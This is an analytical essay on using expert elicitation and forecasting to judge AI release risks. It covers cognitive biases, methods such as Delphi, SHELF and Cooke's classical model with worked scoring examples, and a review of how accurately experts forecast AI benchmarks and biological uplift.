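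Professionals, too, can be swayed by a figure they see before making an estimate. In a 1987 experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents toured a house and read a booklet that gave either a high or a low asking price. The two groups' valuations differed by 41% of the gap between the asking prices, compared with 48% for business students, but the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them. People assessing a new AI model usually know how the company graded the previous model's risk. If that grade was "very low", they may well stay too close to it even when the new evidence is worse.

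The wording of a question can have a large effect on experts' answers. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 84% of the doctors chose surgery when told that 90% of patients survived the first month after it, but only 50% did when told that 10% died in that month. METR may still have been right to call the slanted wording of Anthropic's staff survey a minor issue. Friedman also found that security officials were especially prone to giving too much credence to false claims. A survey that asks only whether a model is safe might therefore get a more reassuring answer than one that also asks whether it is dangerous.

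Motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits them or their side, is probably the greatest worry when a company assesses its own product. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score how dangerous several offenders were, using standard scales and identical files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. At that gap, about 80% of the prosecution group would score above the defence group's average. The experts had already been promised their fee and had no other stake in the verdict, whereas AI companies' staff often own shares in their employer.

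People may also be too optimistic about their own field for non-financial reasons. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), researchers predicted whether repeated experiments would confirm earlier results. They gave a chance of 75% or more in 63% of their forecasts within their own area of expertise, compared with 51% outside it. Their forecasts within their own area were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Staff who build safeguards might be similarly optimistic about how well those safeguards work.

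Groups can suppress the doubts of their members. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. The students went along with the actors about a third of the time, although people answering alone almost never made the mistake. These errors fell by about three-quarters when one other person gave the right answer. Judging a model is much harder than comparing lines, so members of a safety committee have more reason to defer to the majority and may not notice themselves doing it.

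Discussion can also help. Participants in Burgman and colleagues' workshops gave private estimates before and after discussion, and average accuracy improved at every workshop. But agreement alone is not evidence of accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared 40 panels totalling 698 experts. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues about which ranges contained the true value tended to be the most accurate in panels that were well calibrated overall, but the least accurate in poorly calibrated ones. How much weight a unanimous vote that a model is below a threshold deserves therefore depends on how well calibrated the group is.

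People who learn about a risk from experience often give too little weight to rare disasters. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble. Others learned the odds by sampling the outcomes as often as they liked, and 72% of them took it. They typically sampled each option only seven or eight times. Anyone who samples a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9⁷). Staff who have worked on a dozen uneventful releases have learned about the risk in much the same way, although the chance of the disaster they worry about is probably far below 10%.

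### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgment, whereas Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were very good. They expected to disagree, but concluded in their 2009 paper that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that expertise depends on conditions like these.

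Fire commanders can often sense that a building is about to collapse, because burning buildings give warning signs and commanders have seen many fires. Experienced nurses can recognise infections in newborn babies before blood tests come back positive. A stock trader may have just as much experience, but any public clue to a share's future price should already be reflected in its current price.

The table applies the two conditions to judgments in a release decision.

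| Judgment | Are there reliable patterns to learn? | When does the expert find out? |
|---|---|---|
| How a model will score on a familiar test | Usually | Within days |
| Whether outside testers will get past a filter | To some extent | Within weeks |
| Whether better capability elicitation would raise a score | To some extent, but they change with each generation | Within months, if somebody tries |
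| Whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help | Unclear | Rarely, and only after a long laboratory trial |
| How likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe | Unknown | Perhaps never |

Judgments about catastrophic risk matter most, but they are the least likely to meet the conditions for accurate expert judgment. Suppose one expert thinks each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. The probability of 50 releases without a catastrophe is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) if the first expert is right and about 95% (0.999⁵⁰) if the second is. After several years and 50 such releases, the record would favour the second expert by a factor of only 1.6, which is very weak evidence.

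Experts can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early-twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. Companies may face a milder version of this problem. If a company adds strong safeguards and nothing bad happens, its staff cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous. If it leaves the safeguards out and nobody detects the misuse that follows, the decision will look correct.

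Models also change every few months, so experts may not have time to learn how one behaves before they have to judge the next. Some of what they learn carries over, but some, such as how much computing time a test needs, soon goes out of date.

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. People cannot feel the difference. Their confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, so weak, redundant evidence can make them very sure. A researcher who is excellent at predicting an AI model's test scores could feel just as confident about the chance that it causes a catastrophe, with much less reason. Companies could at least have staff write down their predictions before each test, which would show how well calibrated they are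 where feedback exists.

### The defence of expert judgment

Much of the evidence against expert judgment comes from comparing it with more accurate methods. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in 1954 and found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes more accurately than clinicians did in almost every case. But researchers had fitted those formulas to records of what happened to earlier students, patients or prisoners. No such records exist for catastrophes caused by AI, so a company cannot replace its experts with such a formula.

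Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has run many expert elicitations (formal collections of experts' estimates) on climate and energy. His 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* argues that experts' probabilities can be a valuable addition to other evidence. In his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he says they can help when a decision has to be made before the research is finished, but stresses that they are not a cheap substitute for research. Release decisions often have to be made this early, because realistic laboratory trials take too long.

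Deciding whether to release a model would still require judgment if companies refused to ask experts for numbers. A company that follows the precautionary rule and releases a model without extra safeguards has implicitly judged that the chance of danger is below some level, even if nobody wrote the level down.

Morgan also warns that experts' estimates are subject to the same biases as everyone else's, and that words are too imprecise for expressing probabilities. When he asked a committee of science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency what "likely" meant, the lowest probabilities they would call likely differed by a factor of about 10,000.

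Morgan's other caution, which is harder for AI companies to deal with, is that some subjects have experts who know a great deal but can't predict outcomes. He thinks this is more likely the more an outcome depends on human behaviour. A biologist may be able to estimate whether a protocol would work, but a company may find nobody who can reliably estimate how many groups will try to make a weapon or whether one of them would use it.

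## Methods for collecting and combining expert estimates

A company that has to rely on experts can choose how to question them and combine their answers. Since the 1950s, researchers have developed formal procedures for expert elicitation, mostly for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions, where people had to make decisions before better data were available. The procedures differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and who produces the final estimate.

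### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to get the benefits of a group discussion without the social pressure. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer privately and give their reasons. The facilitator then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their estimates. This continues for several rounds, ideally until the answers stop changing. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator can average their final answers.

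In an early test of Delphi that RAND published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody learned the right answer, so the test showed that Delphi can bring experts' estimates closer together, but not that it makes them more accurate.

The IDEA protocol is a shorter variant with two rounds of estimates. Its name stands for its four steps:

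1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts see each other's estimates and talk about them with a facilitator.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, usually with equal weights.

The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and the experts do not have to agree at the end. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) lists the four answers experts usually give about each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Experts are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when the analyst asks for a range at a fixed level, such as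 90%.

The analyst then has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best estimate of a novice's chance of completing a step towards a weapon is 5%, and the expert is 60% confident that the chance is between 2% and 10%. To turn this into a 90% range, the analyst can multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The new range runs from 0.5% to 12.5%.

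Either method would have improved Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, because all 16 respondents would have seen the others' reasons and answered again, not just the five who gave worrying answers.

### SHELF and SSHAC

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which produces a single probability distribution that all the experts accept. The experts first read a shared summary of the evidence and practise on an example. Each then privately writes down a plausible range, a median and usually the quartiles, the points that divide the probability into four equal parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows all the curves to the group.

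In SHELF, the experts discuss their differences and then try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This is easier than agreeing on what they personally believe, because an observer could give some weight to a view that most of the group rejects. The facilitator checks the result by stating what it implies, such as a 5% chance that the true value is above a certain point. The method depends heavily on the facilitator, because a dominant expert could otherwise steer the group.

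The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a more elaborate process to assess earthquake hazards at nuclear plants. It is known as SSHAC, after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which proposed it in 1997. Two large studies in the 1980s had given very different hazard estimates for the same plants in the eastern United States, and the committee thought such problems were often due to procedure rather than science.

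SSHAC assigns participants separate roles. Resource experts present data without arguing for a conclusion. Proponents argue for a particular interpretation and defend it against challenges. Evaluators, who must not favour any one interpretation, weigh the arguments and build a probability distribution that covers all the technically defensible views. A peer review panel follows the work from the start and checks both the procedure and the reasoning. The most thorough versions involve several workshops and can take years.

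An AI company could use SSHAC's division of roles without spending years on the process. At Anthropic, the staff who criticise a risk assessment start from a draft that already has a conclusion. Under SSHAC, one group would argue that the model is over the threshold and another that it is not, and separate evaluators would then estimate the probability that it is.

### Different averages, different decisions

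If the experts still disagree at the end, the analyst has to choose how to combine their answers, and the choice can affect the decision. Suppose three experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 3.7%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 1%. If a miss would do 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, the precautionary rule set out earlier requires stricter safeguards above 2%. The company would add them if it used the ordinary average but not if it used the geometric mean.

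Averaging ranges causes a similar problem. If one expert's range is 1% to 3% and another's is 20% to 40%, averaging the endpoints gives 10.5% to 21.5%, which misses the first range entirely and barely overlaps the second. The alternative is to average the experts' full probability distributions, so that each expert contributes half of the total probability. The combined distribution is much wider and preserves the disagreement.

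Averaging the endpoints is common because it is simple, but it tends to produce overconfident results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that it failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of 33 studies. One extreme answer can also move an average a long way, especially when there are only a few experts. Adding experts may not solve this if they give only single best guesses. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that such guesses are occasionally so far off that their average may not stabilize as the group grows.

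### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know. Experts answer these along with questions about the quantities of interest. For each question, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

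These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should therefore expect 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 of the true answers to fall in the four ranges. The calibration score measures how far the actual counts are from this. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the shares of true answers in each range and *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the expected shares, the analyst first calculates

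*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

and then, for *N* seed questions,

calibration score = 1 − *F*(2*NI*)

where *F* is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard statistical function. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.

Suppose an expert's counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The two outer ranges contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.139, and the two inner ranges contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094. Their sum, *I*, is 0.0444, so 2*NI* is 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89 and the score is about 0.83.

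If the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, the outer ranges contribute 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.075 and the inner ranges contribute 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.324. So *I* is 0.751, 2*NI* is 15.0, and the score is about 0.002. The table adds two more cases. One of them, with counts of 1, 2, 5 and 2, is a worked example from TU Delft's *2.3.4 Computing calibration scores*.

| True answers in the four ranges | 2*NI* | Calibration score |
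|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 2, 5, 2 | 4.74 | 0.19 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

No expert can score above 0.83 with ten questions, because a higher score would require a fraction of an answer to fall in a range. The formula penalises ranges that are too wide as well as too narrow, so an expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten answers scores lower than one whose ranges miss two.

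An expert could still score well by giving wide ranges that say little, so the model also measures informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

where *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of this interval that the expert's four ranges cover. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who states 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who states 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst averages this score over all the questions.

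An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Suppose the expert with 1, 4, 4 and 1 has an average information score of 0.23, and the one with 3, 2, 2 and 3 has 0.55. The products are about 0.19 and 0.001, so the first expert gets more than 99% of the weight despite being much vaguer. Calibration nearly always determines the weights, because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores typically by a factor of about three.

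The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries different values, combines the remaining experts' distributions each time, and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cutoff that produces the best score. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, one expert received all the weight.

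Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of the damage invasive species do in the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 seed questions that government reports later settled, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats would land in 2006. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. The equally weighted average scored 0.04, whereas the performance-weighted average scored 0.93 and used only two of the nine specialists' estimates. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

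### The Brier score

The classical model needs quantities such as tons or dollars. For events that either happen or do not, forecasters more often use the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that outside testers will get past a new filter within a week. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they do and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they do not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

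Experts get the best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. An expert who believes the chance is 80% and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 100% to sound confident would give an expected score of 0.2, which is worse.

The Brier score is of little use for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and one of 0.1% scores 0.000001, so both look almost perfect.

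### Does weighting beat a plain average?

Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 early studies. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, those comparisons used the performance-weighting model's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had determined the weights. They therefore don't show that performance weighting does better on new questions.

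A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the result. Robert Clemen first tried this in 2008 by removing one question at a time. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in one analysis, but none in a later one that covered more studies.

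Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against his method, because it removes evidence in favour of the experts who got that question right. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. If weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, both experts get the same weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined forecast for the removed toss is then 68% heads, although it was a tail. The reverse happens when the analyst removes a head, so the combination looks worse than it is.

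Colson and Cooke's 2017 study split the seed questions in every possible way, using 80% to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. It found that performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 cases, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Its combined score averaged 1.4 times that of equal weighting, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights.

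The gain also came entirely from narrower ranges. On the new questions, performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. That may suit an engineer who needs a precise estimate, but a range that is too narrow is more harmful to a company worried about a rare catastrophe. For that company, the 26 wins are weaker evidence for performance weighting than they appear.

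Weighting experts by performance also improves single best estimates, but simpler changes help too. Cooke and colleagues compared forecasting methods using data from 530 experts. The median of the performance-weighted distribution was 65% better than the average of the experts' own medians. The median of the equally weighted distribution was 46% better than that average, and it requires no seed questions.

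Hemming and colleagues tried the classical model on eight groups, 58 people in all, who had answered 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Weighting typically made the groups' estimates more informative but no better calibrated, and the researchers concluded that nobody can be sure in advance that it will help. They also found the calibration score very sensitive to single answers. The best individual scored 0.53 rather than the maximum of 0.93 only because one more answer fell outside that person's ranges.

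Ten questions are too few to measure calibration precisely. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of missing at most one of the ten answers and so looking well calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The classical model can therefore identify very poor experts, but it is much less reliable at ranking the decent ones.

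The formula also assumes that the seed questions are independent. If they all concern the same economy, one unexpected recession could make a well-calibrated expert wrong about most of them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated such cases and found that a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts could reject up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

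Weighting is most useful when some of the experts give very poor estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's method with language models as the experts. Plain averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. For a small panel of carefully chosen people, equal weights are probably a sensible default, with seed questions to catch anyone who is badly overconfident.

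### Expert panels on AI risk

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used expert panels to translate test scores into estimates of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, asked experts how likely a cybercrime group was to create working malware for an attack on a large company. The experts were told to assume a 25% chance without AI. They then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. For each task, they estimated the chance if that task were the hardest the group's AI model could solve.

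The team followed the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each task. The experts thought the models of the time raised the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

That last range was wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard challenges would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development was much messier than isolated puzzles and that few criminals would know how to use a model well. Each group had converged on its own argument, so if SaferAI had run only one group, it would have reported a narrower range and missed the main source of uncertainty.

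Two of the seven experts who finished the pilot misinterpreted the question, and the team excluded their answers. Others made different assumptions about the target's defences and about whether the model could solve a task once or every time. With only 15 minutes per task, the experts had little chance to clarify the question.

The follow-up was much larger. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, they multiplied four factors:

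expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the expected damage would roughly double to $104 million (1.2⁴ = 2.07). A company that measured only the chance of success would miss most of this increase.

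Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to give up to 50 estimates per round, so the team could not do the same for every scenario. For the other eight, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times theirs. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from a model that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense because that model could also solve the easier ones. The human experts were not always careful either, and one gave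 a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI.

In the models, AI already increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but SaferAI's team advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. That advice seems right, especially for the scenarios with no human panel. The exercise is still useful because critics can dispute it one step at a time, as they can with Anthropic's estimate for new biological weapons.

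Researchers have also proposed using panels to assess safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a variant of Delphi, with language models as the experts, to estimate how likely each claim is to be true given the evidence for it. One such claim is that a company would take its model offline within a day if the safety case no longer held. Estimating that probability requires predicting whether executives would accept the cost, which no test of the model can show.

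Panels of experts simulated by a language model are cheap and fast, but they are a poor substitute for independent experts. Changing the model's persona or the randomness of its answers produces different estimates without adding new knowledge. If the model underestimates a danger, all its personas may underestimate it too. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of such panels, cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

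### Using these methods before a release

Few people know enough about both frontier models and weapons or hacking, and many of those who do work for AI companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its larger study and recruited nine. People who share an employer or a source of information also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a bigger panel helps. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then for *n* experts

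standard deviation of the average error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging the estimates of nine experts reduces the typical error by two-thirds, compared with one expert's estimate, if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging nine estimates reduces the typical error by only about 25%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by only 29%. A company would therefore gain more from a few experts with different backgrounds than from another hundred of its own staff.

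Outside experts also need access to the evidence, much of which companies keep secret. A company could bring in a small panel under a confidentiality agreement, or start with employees who already have access. Anthropic, for example, could privately ask each employee who sees its unredacted Risk Report for a probability. Their errors would be correlated, but the chief executive could see from the spread of their answers whether "low" was a shared view or a compromise.

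Experts can do much of their work before testing starts, which makes deadlines easier to meet. SaferAI's experts said what they would conclude about any model that could solve a given task, so anyone could later look up the answer for a new model. OpenAI's expert survey on the Critical cutoffs for biology was similar. OpenAI could also have asked security experts in advance how likely a model that broke into one hardened browser and one operating system would be to succeed against many other systems. Experts who give their estimates before seeing the results also have less room to adjust their standards to suit a launch. But these estimates go out of date when models saturate the tests behind them, so a company would have to collect new ones regularly.

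Writing good seed questions is the hardest part. Colson and Cooke advise drawing them from the experts' own field and making them closely resemble the real questions, since performance on general knowledge does not predict performance on specialist subjects. A company could ask its experts to predict a new model's scores on unpublished tests, how long outside testers will take to get past a filter, or the result of a laboratory trial that is still running. Many of these answers would depend on how capable the new model is, so ten questions about one model might give only as much information as a few independent ones. Spreading the questions over several models and companies would help.

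A company could use seed questions, whose answers are already known, to weight its experts' estimates of what a model can do. It would have little basis for applying the same weights to their estimates of the resulting harm, because there have been no AI catastrophes to write seed questions about.

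## How AI experts' own estimates have fared

Researchers can now score a fair number of forecasts about AI. Most are about test results, and a few are about what people can do with a model's help. People have also estimated how much AI speeds up their own work, and a few experiments have checked such estimates. Forecasts and estimates have been too high on some questions and too low on others.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

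The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when language models would reach various levels of biological ability. Most participants expected that it would take until after 2030 for a model to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

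The mistake about timing also affected the experts' estimates of risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. For one person to hold both views consistently, they would have to think a model had at most a 20% chance of reaching that level in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians need not be consistent in this way, but the 0.3% estimate seems to have depended on the experts expecting this capability to arrive late. By their own estimates, they should have raised the risk fivefold once they heard about o3.

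A later survey gives some reason to doubt that o3 matching the virologists would have changed the earlier forecasters' estimates as much as they predicted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after that result. Their median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. This may be because they were different people, or because some didn't know about o3's result. But people may also be poor at predicting how much news would change their minds.

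The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of a randomized trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, including some without their biological safeguards. The table shows the share of novices the forecasters expected to complete all three tasks.

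| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual rates correspond to five people without language models and four with them. Chance can strongly affect numbers this small, but a 95% confidence interval for the second group reaches only about 13%, so chance does not explain the gap between 27% and 5.2%. The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard their routine tasks are for beginners. However, the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

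Specialists expected AI progress on a written virology test to come years later than it did, but their estimates of the practical help that models of the same period would give were several times too high. A company that responded to the first error by raising all its estimates would have made the second one worse. Active Site's trial tested models from the summer of 2025, so it is poor evidence about what novices could do with current ones. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with language models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026.

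### Benchmarks and mathematics

The institute had also run a tournament in 2022, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. On three AI benchmarks and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which experts had considered 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

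The four misses, all in the same direction, are not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would probably have missed all four. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least 30, and they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

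The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that, over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, to roughly the same level as the rules. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so the superforecasters' worse results on AI do not show that they are worse forecasters in general.

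Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025 the panel's median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five. Luck could easily account for one or two of those, but not for reaching the score five years earlier than forecast.

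In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

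The same experts expected AI to handle 8-hour tasks by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours some time in 2030 means doubling only every two and a half to three years. The panel therefore predicted that progress would continue at the same pace for the rest of the year and then slow to about a quarter of that pace. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but the forecast could also reflect a habit of giving round, distant dates for anything that sounds impressive.

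Events overtook a forecast about mathematics even faster. In late summer 2025, 277 experts on the panel gave a median 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. These are famous open problems, each with a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) quotes one expert who thought that current AI could not do such creative mathematical work. A year later, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* describes the dispute this set off among mathematicians.

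Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this result alone does not prove the panel wrong. Some panellists had also given low estimates because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If the question depends on an award being made, they could be marked right about 2027 even though they misjudged what AI would do.

### A year of forecasts with a fixed deadline

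The fairest test so far is probably a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted how far AI would have advanced by the end of 2025. Everyone made forecasts for the same date, and Epoch AI scored every question. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
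|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those in the 2022 tournament. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The least accurate was on hacking, which matters most for a release decision. Many respondents misjudged the models and also wrongly expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract.

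The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity going from low to medium, 65% for model autonomy doing the same, and 30% for biological and other weapons going from medium to high. All three increases happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

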